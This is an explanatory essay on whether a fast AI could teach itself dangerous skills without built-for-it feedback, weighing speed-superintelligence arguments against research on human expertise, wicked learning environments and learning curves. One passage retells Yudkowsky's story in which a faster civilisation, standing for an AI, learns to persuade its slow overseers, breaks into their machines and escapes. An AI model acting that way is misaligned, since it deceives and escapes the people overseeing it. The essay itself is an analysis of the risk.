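# Does unlimited time let an AI acquire dangerous expertise without designed feedback?

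## What does it mean to say that enough time brings mastery?

Expertise is reliably good performance at one kind of task, such as reading X-rays, playing chess or finding flaws in computer programs. People acquire most of it through practice, which depends on feedback, meaning any signal of how well an attempt went. Designed feedback is feedback that someone built for the learner. Teachers, coaches and examiners design much of the feedback people receive, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) design graded exercises, software tests and numerical rewards for their systems.

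According to a long-standing argument about advanced AI, a capable enough system could do without designed feedback. Computers are fast and do not tire, and anyone with one copy of a program can run a thousand, so such a system might put centuries of effort into a subject over a weekend. Given that much time, the reasoning goes, it would master whatever a mind can master, including skills its developers never taught it and do not want it to have.

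### Fast minds and little data

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), used the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that does what a human mind does, only much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines a simulated human brain on fast hardware. At 10,000 times biological speed, it would read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Bostrom adds that the outside world would seem slow to such a mind. At 10,000 times biological speed, a dropped teacup would seem to take hours to reach the carpet.

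Bostrom's book also describes collective superintelligence (many lesser minds working together) and quality superintelligence (a mind that can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot). According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom thinks each form suits different tasks but could eventually produce the others, so their "indirect reach" is the same. If he is right, a mind no cleverer than a person could eventually achieve anything a cleverer mind could, if only by using its extra centuries to build the cleverer mind.

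Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, had already made a companion argument about data. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), the stars begin to flicker at one bit per second, and people on an Earth with an average IQ of 140 try to decode the signal. They receive about four million bits in the first month and a half, then further batches ten years apart. From these they work out that the bits are pictures of a world with five spatial dimensions, and they infer much of its physics. The senders are slow, fairly dim beings whose computer is running our universe. In all, it takes half a billion human years, or three of the aliens' days, for humanity to decode the message, learn the aliens' psychology, persuade them to give it access to their internet, break into their machines and build its own technology in their world.

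The humans in the story stand for an AI, and the aliens stand for us. The humans, who are the faster civilisation, learn persuasion, hacking and molecular engineering without being taught. The story still circulates. Arthur Frost adapted it for a video in 2024, and Yudkowsky reviewed the new text.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein fell absurdly short of making full use of the evidence. One bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the probability remaining across the competing hypotheses, so *n* ideally informative bits can single out one of 2ⁿ equally likely hypotheses, and twenty bits are enough for a million. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. But he also says that a bit uncorrelated with some quantity carries no information about it, so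 studying that bit for longer would reveal nothing about the quantity.

The plot also supports pure thought less than the moral does, because the scientists have ways of finding out that they are wrong as well as a great deal of time. After ten years of analysis by most of the planet's talent, two rival theories of the message remain. The first 128 bits of the second batch, about two minutes of signal, rule out one of them. The scientists also test their models by showing bright students only the first 32 rows of the grid and checking the students' predictions against the other 224.

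### Thoughts without results

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, attacked this whole style of reasoning four months later in *Thinkism* (2008), on the blog The Technium. Thinkism is his name for the belief that problems can be solved just by thinking about them smartly enough. He found it in an essay urging work towards superhuman AI, which supposed that even humans could probably overcome the remaining technical difficulties "given hundreds of years to think about it." Kelly replied that an intelligence cut off from experiment "can have thoughts but not results." Nobody can learn how a cell ages by reading and contemplating the literature, he argued, because the answer isn't there. Someone has to run the experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. He also argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new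 about subatomic particles without a collider.

Kelly granted that AI would speed science up, perhaps a lot. His opponents adopted his word "thinkism". In *Think twice*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter states the intuition in its strongest form, using "superintelligence" for a mind clever enough to achieve nearly anything it likes "by sheer thinkism". Another confirms that this is the standard meaning on the forum.

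The falling apple example shows where the two sides disagree. titotal, the pen name of a computational physicist, worked through it in 2023. An observer learns a lot from the first few frames, but once it knows that the apple accelerates steadily, frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. The relevant signal, the gravitational attraction between objects, is also far too weak for a webcam to detect. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about two trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on each of them roughly ten billion times harder. Henry Cavendish could measure gravity between objects in a laboratory only by building an apparatus that shut out everything else. titotal accepts that an AI could work out the laws of physics from the same experimental results far faster than humanity did, but denies that it could do so without those results.

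This does not strictly refute Yudkowsky, who wrote only that general relativity would be a hypothesis under consideration. But it does show that merely considering the right hypothesis achieves little. A mind with unlimited time can list every simple law of gravity, but most of them are wrong, and it needs evidence from outside itself to rule those out.

However, Zahavy (2026) points out in *LLMs can't jump* that Einstein had too few observations to reach general relativity by generalising from them. Zahavy argues that Einstein instead made a leap to new axioms, of a kind that large language models (LLMs, the technology behind today's chatbots) are structurally unable to make. If Zahavy is right about Einstein, a lack of data is a weaker objection to the time argument than Kelly supposed, at least for finding the right idea, though confirming general relativity still took telescopes and a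 solar eclipse.

Researchers have begun to test this directly. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed in February 2026 training a language model only on what people knew by 1911 to see whether it rediscovers general relativity. An independent researcher tried something similar with text from before 1900, according to a *Nature* report recounted in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026). Given a description of the photoelectric effect, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. But it mostly failed and imitated the phrasing of old physics books. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems, all obeying Newton's law, and it came up with different wrong laws of gravity for different systems.

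These models are small, and one restricted to Victorian text has much less to learn from than a current model, so their failures are weak evidence of what a stronger system would do. 张 also reports a success from May 2026, when an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Mullainathan called genuine conceptual progress. But mathematics is a special case because a solver can check each step of a proof without waiting for real-world results.

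In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, tried to turn the dispute into something one could estimate. He considers a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He rejects both the view that it would transform the world in days and the view that it would add little. Just as economists ask how much one more worker adds when machines are scarce, Amodei proposes asking how much additional intelligence helps when something else is scarce. One limit is the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow no faster when the experimenter is smarter, and many experiments have to follow one another. Data may also be scarce, as in particle physics. Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than we can. Laws, human habits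 and physics itself are also limits.

Amodei thinks these limits can change, since a clever enough system could invent a laboratory method that replaces a slow animal study. As evidence that a lack of insight sometimes delays progress, he notes that biologists knew from the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see what it could be used for. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a forum discussion of the essay, objected that he gives no reason why AI should stop near the level of the best humans. Amodei answers in a footnote that AI will probably help to build better AI, but with a smaller effect than people imagine, because the returns to intelligence diminish there too.

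### What "time" is made of

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "time", which can mean four things. A learner can think longer about one problem. It can make more attempts, producing a thousand candidate answers instead of one. It can have more trials, which are attempts whose results it can observe. Or more calendar time can pass, during which experiments finish and other people publish new work.

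Speed increases the first two almost without limit, though extra attempts can overlap. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expects that as developers put more computing power and more AI agents on a problem, more of the work will be repetition. Suppose a mind thinks *s* times faster than a person, one trial takes *w* days in the real world, and the mind can run *k* trials side by side. In *T* days it gets *sT* days' worth of thinking but only about *kT/w* trials, a number that does not depend on *s*. Bostrom's 10,000-fold mind, running one week-long experiment at a time, would see 52 results in a calendar year, with more than 190 years' worth of thinking time between one result and the next.

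Larger *k* helps when the experiments are independent but not when each depends on the last. If the trial is itself a computation, such as running a program to see whether it crashes, *w* falls to seconds or less and is barely a bottleneck. A fast learner's advantage can therefore differ enormously between skills, even if it is equally intelligent in all of them.

### Where the learner's corrections come from

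A trial is useful only to the extent that the learner can learn from its result. Without designed feedback, the learner can still get information from two other sources. The world provides some, even if nobody intended it, when programs crash, laboratory cultures die or investments lose money. The learner can also create its own feedback by writing tests, building a simulator, playing against a copy of itself or grading its own answers.

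The distinctions between these kinds of feedback are not sharp. An agent on the internet will find compilers and proof checkers that people built for their own purposes, and can use them like any other part of its surroundings. A test suite is designed feedback if a developer wrote it for the agent, and self-made feedback if the agent wrote it. If the agent misunderstood the task, the tests it wrote may contain the same misunderstanding as its answer. Yudkowsky's scientists made some of their own feedback by holding back rows of the grid, but the rows themselves came from the aliens.

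The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined how well human experts learn from the signals the world itself provides, and Sotala extended the question to machines in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016).

### Training a model and running one

Today's systems complicate the question further because they do most of their learning before anyone uses them. A language model is a mathematical function containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In the first phase of training, software gives the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The software compares this prediction with the actual next word or fragment to compute an error *L*, then adjusts every weight *w* slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error: *w* becomes *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where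 η is a small step size. It repeats this over trillions of words. In a later phase, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a checker scores the attempts. The checker can be a test suite, a human, another model or anything else that judges success. The software then changes the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely.

An agent is a model that acts in repeated steps. At each step, a surrounding program gives the model its goal and a record of events so far. The model outputs an action, such as a web search or a command, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the record. The "powerful AI" that Amodei describes works like this for hours, days or weeks.

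The weights usually stay fixed during all those cycles, so whatever the agent found out an hour ago exists only as text, in the record or in files it saved. These notes can stop it from repeating a mistake, and they can hold a working program for later use. But the agent is in much the same position as a person with no long-term memory and an excellent diary, who could look up what happened yesterday but couldn't become a better violinist. Training changes how a model responds to every later situation, including ones that no note mentions. Notes change only the text the model has in front of it, and it can take in a limited amount at once.

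An agent with enough computing power could get around this by training a new version of itself. That training would need an error or reward signal, so the question of where the feedback comes from would remain.

### Which skills matter

Dangerous capabilities are abilities that could enable severe harm. The leading developers publish safety frameworks that name the ones calling for extra safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracks help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Anthropic's 2025 policy focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and on automated AI research. Google DeepMind's framework covers similar abilities and, since September 2025, harmful manipulation, meaning the power to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale.

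They differ widely in how quickly and how clearly the world reports success. An exploit either opens the machine or does not, usually within seconds. Biological experiments can take weeks, and a campaign to shift public opinion may never yield a clean verdict. A claim that an AI could teach itself "dangerous skills" in general therefore runs together cases that may come out differently. The claim itself comes in three versions that evidence can test:

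1. Time alone is enough. An AI that thinks for longer and makes more attempts, with nothing outside it to check the results, keeps getting better until it reaches expert level. If performance levels off while the thinking continues, this version fails.
2. Time is enough together with feedback that the AI finds in the world or makes for itself. This version needs cases in which a system improved a great deal without anyone building the checker, and it is in trouble wherever self-made checkers turn out to reward wrong answers.
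3. Time is enough together with transfer, which is skill learned on one kind of task that improves performance on another. An AI could then train on tasks with cheap and reliable checkers, such as mathematics and programming, and arrive already competent at tasks where feedback is slow or missing. Here the evidence to look for is a gain on those other tasks that follows from the training and that practice on the tasks themselves cannot explain.

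## When does experience make people skilled?

Most professionals spend far longer working than training. A doctor may see patients for thirty years after their final exam, and a fund manager may pick shares for just as long without ever being taught how. Such careers test whether people master a skill given enough time, and psychologists have studied enough of them to show roughly when they do.

### Regular tasks and quick results

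In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein tried to work out why experts looked so different to each of them. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, and he remained just as sure after figures from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value. Klein studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single course of action, imagined carrying it out and went ahead, generally with good results.

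They took their account of intuition from the psychologist Herbert Simon, who held that it is simply recognition. A cue in the situation brings back information from memory, and that information supplies the answer. By one estimate, a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe the experiments behind this view. Masters considered fewer but better moves than novices did. They also recalled a board better after a brief look, but lost this advantage when the experimenters arranged the pieces at random. So a master's advantage comes mainly from knowing patterns rather than from calculating faster, and a novice who could think a thousand times faster would still lack those patterns.

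Recognition can be trusted only if the task is regular, which for Kahneman and Klein means that cues a person could identify have stable relationships with what happens next. The learner also needs prolonged practice, with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

Nurses in newborn intensive care units had both. Some could pick out infants with dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found cues that nobody had taught the nurses and that had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few of these cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. This is one of the best human examples of skill that grew out of feedback nobody designed.

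Share prices are at the other extreme. If public information could predict how a particular share will do, traders would already have used it and the price would reflect it. A trader therefore has no stable pattern to learn, however many years they spend looking. This limit comes from the task, so it would apply to any learner with the same information.

An environment can be regular even when individual outcomes are uncertain, as in poker. Suppose a player can pay 20 to stay in a hand and has a one-in-four chance of winning a pot of 100. The expected gain is 0.25 × 100 − 0.75 × 20 = 10, so paying is right even though the player will lose three times out of four. The player can learn almost nothing about whether the decision was good from a single hand, because individual results vary by about 52 around that average. Over 400 such hands, the uncertainty in the average falls to 52/√400, or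 2.6, and the profit becomes obvious. The odds stay the same from one hand to the next, so luck only increases the number of trials a learner needs, which would give a tireless machine an advantage.

Kahneman and Klein concluded that where cues are valid and feedback is good, people with enough talent will eventually become skilled. This is close to the time argument but adds the conditions it leaves out, and "eventually" can be a long time. *Expertise*, a chapter from a course on decision-making, describes a 1991 experiment in which Ball and colleagues had 72 business students play 20 rounds of a bidding game. In each round, a student made an offer for a company and then saw how much money the offer had gained or lost. Only five students learned that the best offer was zero.

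In the usual version of the game, the company is worth anything from 0 to 100 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to the buyer. The owner knows the value and accepts any offer that covers it. An accepted bid of *b* therefore buys a company worth, on average, *b*/2 to its owner and 3*b*/4 to the buyer, so the buyer loses *b*/4 on average. But one accepted bid in three makes a profit, which is enough to keep people bidding. Twenty rounds is not many, and more might have helped, but anyone who did this calculation would have needed none. Thinking can replace feedback when a learner knows all the rules, but most professions don't come with a complete list of them.

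### Why some professions have experts and others don't

Researchers had disagreed for years about whether experts were any good. Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that this was because they had studied different kinds of experts. Decision researchers had mostly studied experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had studied experts in fields such as physics.

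Shanteau found good performance among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. Performance was poor among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Shanteau then looked for features of the work that separated the two groups.

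| Good expert performance | Poor expert performance |
|---|---|
| What the expert judges stays the same | It changes |
| Decisions concern things | Decisions concern behaviour |
| Experts agree on what they are looking at | Experts disagree |
| Problems are more predictable | Problems are less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| Tasks repeat | Each task is unique |
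| Feedback is available | Feedback is unavailable |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
| The problem breaks into parts | It does not |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

Feedback is one of ten rows in the table, and the features listed tend to occur together. A grain inspector's work has almost everything in the left column and a psychiatrist's has much of the right, so comparing them cannot show which feature matters most. The table is better evidence that the kind of work matters than that feedback in particular does.

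The professions that appear on both lists suggest that a job title is too broad a unit for judging expertise. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for being skilled at only some of a profession's tasks, and they think it is the rule. An auditor may be expert at judging unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than they predict hail. By the same reasoning, a learner that has mastered part of a dangerous field may have made no progress on the rest of it.

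### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

Early in the twentieth century, a physician in a New York hospital was famous for detecting typhoid fever before any symptoms were clear. He went from bed to bed feeling patients' tongues, which he believed showed signs of the disease. The patients he picked out did develop typhoid, but he was infecting them himself because he didn't wash his hands between patients.

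The psychologist Robin Hogarth used this story to introduce "wicked" learning environments. *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (Hogarth, 2002) describes a kind environment as one where people get accurate and timely feedback. In a wicked one, feedback is missing or misleading, and people can become confident in judgements that are quite wrong. The typhoid doctor had plenty of clear feedback, but each new patient strengthened his belief in a false theory, so he became more dangerous with practice.

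Symptoms do predict diseases, but emergency-room doctors get little feedback on their diagnoses. *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*, an essay from the business publication Commoncog, quotes Hogarth's description of how these doctors send patients home or to another ward and rarely learn what happened next.

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, made the idea more exact by separating the setting where someone learns from the setting where they use what they learned. An environment is kind if the two match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. In their example, a personnel manager hires only applicants with high test scores, and so never sees how the low scorers would have done. If the new employees also get excellent mentors, they will do well even if the test measures nothing useful.

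More time doesn't remove systematic bias from what a learner gets to see. If a learner estimates some quantity from *n* observations, the expected squared error is *b*² + σ²/*n*, where *b* is that bias and σ measures random variation. More observations shrink the second term towards zero but don't change *b*. A poker player's difficulty comes almost entirely from random variation, while the typhoid doctor's came almost entirely from bias. A mind that worked through a million times as many cases as he did would have had much less random error but the same bias.

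A learner who suspects a bias can test for it. The manager could hire some low scorers, and the doctor could have washed his hands for a month. Learners create their own feedback this way, and an agent with plenty of time might run many such experiments, but it would first have to doubt a method that seemed to be working. Hogarth and colleagues also describe the "hot stove" effect, where someone abandons an option after one bad result and so never learns that the result was a fluke.

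Researchers can sometimes make a wicked environment kind. In experiments by Hogarth and Soyer, participants who watched simulated outcomes of a random process one after another gave quite accurate answers to probability questions that people usually get wrong. But the experimenters could write the simulation only because they already knew the correct probabilities.

### What decades of practice did for doctors and therapists

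*Systematic Review* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) covers 59 articles that compared physicians' age or years in practice with their knowledge or quality of care. In 32 of the 62 evaluations in these articles (52%), more experienced doctors did worse on every outcome measured, and in another 13 (21%) they did worse on some outcomes and no differently on the rest. Thirteen evaluations showed no association. In two, performance rose with experience and later fell. More experienced doctors did better in only two evaluations, and in one of those only on some outcomes.

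All twelve studies of doctors' medical knowledge found that it declined with experience. Of seven studies of patient outcomes, four found worse results for more experienced doctors on at least some measures, and three found no difference. The strongest of the seven covered 39,007 heart attack patients and 4,546 doctors, and found that mortality rose by 0.5% for each year since the doctor had left medical school.

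Nearly all of this evidence compares older doctors with younger ones at a single moment. Choudhry and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that doctors assemble a "toolkit" during training and do not update it regularly. Younger doctors also trained when medicine had begun to rely more on clinical trials, so the gap may be specific to these generations and could shrink. Researchers may have been less likely to publish studies that found no link, and nobody had rigorously tested whether older doctors do better on complex cases. The review is therefore weak evidence that practice makes doctors worse. But it does show that decades of seeing patients did not make up for missing the latest research, a problem an AI would not have if it read every new trial.

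Following the same people over time gives a better test. *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (Goldberg, Rousmaniere et al., 2016) followed 170 therapists at a university counselling centre and 6,591 of their patients, with an average of 4.7 years of data per therapist. Before every session, patients answered 45 questions about their symptoms, relationships and work. The therapy seemed to help, with patients improving by 0.94 standard deviations on average. But for each additional year of a therapist's experience, the average improvement shrank by 0.012 standard deviations, equivalent to about one fewer success among 148 patients. This decline is tiny, and 39% of the therapists improved. *Does practice really make perfect?* (Germer, Weyrich et al., 2022) repeated the analysis with other therapists and found largely no association between experience and results.

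These therapists did have feedback, since they could see their patients' scores at any time and use them as they liked. But a score shows how a patient feels, not which of the therapist's choices made the difference. The signal was also very weak, because differences between therapists explained only about 1% of the variation in how much patients improved. That corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.11 standard deviations between one therapist and the average. Half the therapists had 19 patients or fewer in the data, and an average over 19 patients is uncertain by about 0.25 standard deviations. Most therapists could not have told from their own results whether they were getting better.

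Therapists did become slightly better at keeping patients past the second session. They find out within days whether a patient has come back, so they may have improved at this part of the job because it gives clear results.

### Forecasting, where experts did no better than newspaper readers

The political scientist Philip Tetlock spent many years collecting experts' long-range forecasts of political and economic events, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Kahneman and Klein's summary, these highly educated and experienced people were no better at long-term political forecasting than untrained newspaper readers. They attribute this to the task, arguing that large historical developments are too complex to predict. As an illustration, they ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao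 had been female.

But experts making such forecasts also get little useful feedback. Results arrive years later, are few, and can be interpreted in different ways. Tetlock's findings alone cannot show whether the experts failed because the future was unpredictable or because they had too little feedback to learn from.

Some of the failure is peculiar to humans. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared expert judgement with simple statistical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and about equally well in 65, while the experts did better in 8. Formulas can use weak cues that people miss, and they apply them the same way every time, whereas people given the same case twice often reach different conclusions. A machine could therefore perform better than any human expert has on a task with only slight regularities. But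 building a formula still requires similar cases and a reliable record of how they turned out, so feedback is still necessary.

### Practice that someone designs

The psychologist Anders Ericsson instead thought that years of work do so little because most of it is the wrong kind of practice. In Larrick and Feiler's description of his view, people stop improving once their work stops challenging them, so 10,000 hours of tennis against beginners will not produce a champion. Similarly, someone who has driven to work for decades is a competent driver but far from ready to race.

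Ericsson argued that deliberate practice produces top performers. Safer Society's *OT258 Additional Handouts* (2025) quote his and Andreas Lehmann's 1996 definition of it as "individualized training activities especially designed" to improve particular aspects of someone's performance through repetition and refinement. The learner works on something just beyond their present ability, gets immediate feedback, corrects the error and tries again. In its full form, deliberate practice is designed feedback, with a teacher who knows what the learner should do next.

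Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald published a meta-analysis in 2014, a study that pools the results of many others, measuring how much of the difference in performance between people was associated with differences in how much they had practised. The share was roughly a quarter in games, about a fifth in music and sport, around 5% in education and 1% or less in professions. Practice explained far more of the difference in highly predictable activities than in unpredictable ones, which fits Kahneman and Klein's account well.

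These percentages are shares of variation explained, which are squares of the correlation *r*, so a quarter means a correlation of about 0.5 and 1% means about 0.1. They describe differences between people who have all practised to some extent. If every surgeon had trained for ten years, training would explain none of the differences between surgeons, even though surgeons need training to operate safely. Professional performance is also harder to measure than chess skill, and noisy measurements lower the correlation.

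Ericsson replied that Macnamara and colleagues had counted activities that were not deliberate practice, including some with no teacher, individual goals or immediate feedback. When he and Kyle Harwell reanalysed the studies in 2019 using stricter criteria, practice explained 29% of the variation, or 61% after they corrected for measurement error. His critics answered that his definition had shifted over the years. Even on Ericsson's figures, much of the variation has other causes. His defence also makes designed feedback more important, because he got the higher figures by leaving out practice without it.

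Chow and Miller (2015) tested Ericsson's idea in *The role of deliberate practice*, a small study of 17 therapists and 1,632 clients. Therapists' years of experience did not predict how well their clients fared, but the time therapists spent trying to improve their skills did. With so few therapists, the result could easily be a fluke, or better therapists might enjoy practising more.

A larger study followed 153 therapists and 5,128 patients at a Canadian agency for seven years. According to *Creating a Climate for Therapist Improvement*, an Addiction Counselor CE course based on the study, the agency gave therapists regular feedback on their results, discussed cases that were not progressing, had therapists rehearse particular skills and brought in an outside consultant every month. Its therapists improved over time, unlike those at the university centre. The study covered only one agency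 and had no comparison group, so something else may have caused the improvement. But the contrast suggests that therapists need help using their scores to change how they work.

Accurate feedback can also do harm. In a 1996 meta-analysis, Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi pooled 607 measured effects of feedback on performance, covering more than 23,000 observations. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, but in more than a third of cases it made performance worse. They proposed that feedback helps when it directs people's attention to the task and tends to hurt when it directs attention to themselves, as praise and criticism often do. This explanation may not apply to an AI, which may lack pride. Still, their result shows that more feedback does not always mean more skill.

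### Can people become skilled without feedback?

The strongest objection to the idea that skill requires feedback comes from "ill-structured" fields, where the same concept takes a very different form from one case to the next. Commoncog's essay describes cognitive flexibility theory, which addresses these fields and grew out of research on training doctors faster. Two heart attacks may look little alike, and so may two companies with a competitive advantage. General rules often mislead in such fields, so experts remember many varied cases and piece together comparisons from them. In well-structured subjects such as mathematics, learning the rules is far more efficient.

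Some evidence suggests that expertise exists in such fields. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics* describes an experiment in which experts and novices worked on a moderately ill-structured problem. The experts used fewer pieces of information but chose more informative ones, and their judgements were more accurate and closer to one another's. The experiment shows that the experts were better, but not how they became better.

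Commoncog argues that an ill-structured field isn't necessarily a wicked one. An investor can write down the reasons for a decision in a journal when making it, then check them against the outcome years later. The essay doesn't show that investors who keep journals earn more, but the method at least stops them from rewriting their reasons afterwards.

Learning from cases also involves more feedback than it seems to, because a case history usually includes the outcome of what somebody else tried. An AI that has read millions of case histories has a lot of this second-hand feedback before it acts. But people choose which cases to write up. Hogarth and colleagues point out that journalists who want to know what makes a business succeed tend to study successful ones, and reading more of their articles would only reinforce the bias.

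Tetlock's later work tested what happens when forecasters get proper feedback. From 2011, he and Barbara Mellers led a team in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for questions such as whether a particular leader would still be in office on a given date. The organisers scored them with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always answering 50% scores 0.25.

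Each year the team picked out the top 2% as "superforecasters" and grouped them together. The following year they extended their lead, whereas their results should have slipped back towards the average if they had merely been lucky. Less than an hour of training in probability also made ordinary volunteers about a tenth more accurate. So political events are at least partly predictable, and some of the failure Tetlock had found earlier probably came from the conditions experts work under.

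It is harder to say how much the scoring contributed, because the superforecasters were also clever and motivated, and had teammates to argue with. They received an unusual amount of designed feedback, with precisely worded questions and a numerical score for every answer. Most of the questions resolved within about a year. Tetlock has written that experts' accuracy in his earlier research fell towards chance at around five years ahead, and no tournament has shown that practice can extend that limit very far. Even a forecaster who made thousands of fifty-year predictions in an afternoon would have to wait fifty years to learn from the outcomes.

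## Why do learners stop improving, and does more time help?

When people stop improving, more time could still help if they are stuck below the limit of what anyone could do, but not if they have reached it. Psychologists call a stretch of practice without progress a plateau. They have argued about what plateaus mean since 1897, when William Bryan and Noble Harter published their first study of telegraph operators.

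### Telegraph operators

Telegraph operators had to learn both to send Morse code and to write it down as it came in. Bryan and Harter plotted learners' progress and found that receiving improved, stalled for long periods and then improved again, while sending improved without stalling. They thought receiving stalled because beginners listen for single letters and can't get much faster until they start to recognise whole words and phrases.

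*Motor Control in Keyboard Tasks and Research on Morse Code Copy* (Mullins, 1992) reports that later researchers could not reproduce these plateaus. The explanation that operators listen for words is also doubtful. If they did, random letters should slow them down a lot. Bryan and Harter found that operators received coded text more slowly and less accurately than ordinary words, but Tulloss later found little difference between sentences, unrelated words, nonsense and random letters.

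In the 1940s the psychologist Fred Keller taught Morse code by playing a signal, pausing while the student wrote down the letter, and then having an instructor name it. His students had trouble at only one stage, when the signals came closer together and the instructor named them only at the end of a sequence. Either the faster pace or the delayed feedback could have caused the trouble. Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, credit Keller with showing by 1958 that better training could avoid the plateaus.

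Bryan and Harter also noticed that many operators received messages every day for years without getting faster, yet easily reached a higher speed when they needed it to qualify for a different job. This observation doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. Ericsson and colleagues describe a similar study of typesetters with around ten years of experience, who improved by between 58% and 97% over 20 weeks once they could earn bonuses for higher performance. Some of that gain probably came from working harder, but ten years of practice had clearly not brought them to their limit.

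### The power law of practice

Averaged over many learners, progress looks much smoother. Psychologists have long described it with the power law of practice:

T = A + B·N^(−a)

T is the time a task takes and N is the number of practice attempts. A is the minimum time, which the learner approaches but never reaches. B is the time that practice can remove, and a sets how quickly practice removes it. If A is 10 seconds, B is 90 seconds and a is 0.4, the first attempt takes 100 seconds. The task takes about 15.7 seconds after 1,000 attempts and about 10.4 seconds after a million.

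A person would need nearly 3,000 hours to make those million attempts. A mind running 10,000 times faster could make them in about 18 minutes if each attempt were pure computation. After that, however long it kept practicing, it could cut at most another 0.4 seconds from its time per task, measured on its own clock.

The smooth average can hide how individuals improve, though. In 2000, the psychologists Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort found that an exponential curve, T = A + B·e^(−cN), fits individual learners better than a power law. If some people learn quickly and others slowly, the quick ones soon have little left to gain, and from then on the average falls only as fast as the slow ones improve. The result can look like a power law even if nobody in the group follows one. *Refining the Law of Practice* describes a later comparison in which an exponential with a slow start fit best for most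 kinds of task.

Each attempt closes the same fraction of the remaining gap on an exponential curve, but a shrinking fraction on a power curve. An exponential learner who also starts at 100 seconds and reaches 15.7 after 1,000 attempts will reach 10.4 after 2,000, rather than the million needed on the power curve. Such a learner soon gets nearly all the improvement a method can offer, so most of the extra practice a fast mind could do would bring almost no improvement. Neither formula explains where the floor comes from.

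### Plateaus, dips and leaps

The point where a learner stops improving may be a true limit, or it may come only from how they do the task. In *Plateaus and Asymptotes* (2017), the psychologist Wayne Gray calls the true limit an asymptote, while a plateau may be a "spurious" limit.

People can improve their memory for digits well past what looks like a limit of the brain. Most people can repeat back about seven digits after hearing them once, but a student who practised for many months in a study by William Chase and Anders Ericsson eventually managed about 80. According to Matuschak, in *Performance plateaus often require a change in approach to surmount*, he was stuck on a plateau until he stopped rehearsing the digits and switched to a mnemonic, turning groups of digits into running times.

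Sporting records show much the same pattern. In 1968 Dick Fosbury won the Olympic high jump by going over the bar backwards, and other jumpers soon copied him. Ericsson and colleagues note that the best performance in some Olympic events has improved by more than half since the Games began. Equipment explains part of this, but running and swimming times also fell a great deal even though equipment changed little.

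Gray and his colleague John Lindstedt argue that learners often get worse before they get better. Performance dips while someone tries a new method and, if the method works, then jumps above the level that steady practice would have produced. Destefano and Gray (2016), in *Where Should Researchers Look for Strategy Discoveries*, looked for this pattern in Space Fortress, a video game that psychologists use to study skill. Nine students each played it for 31 hours. Their average score followed the standard learning curve, but no individual's score did.

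Players fly a spaceship around a fortress and score points by destroying the fortress and the mines that chase them. A mine appears five seconds after the player destroys the fortress or another mine. In game 74, one student destroyed the fortress so quickly and often that few mines appeared. This takes great skill, but the student earned few points from mines, scored about a fifth less than usual and dropped the strategy immediately.

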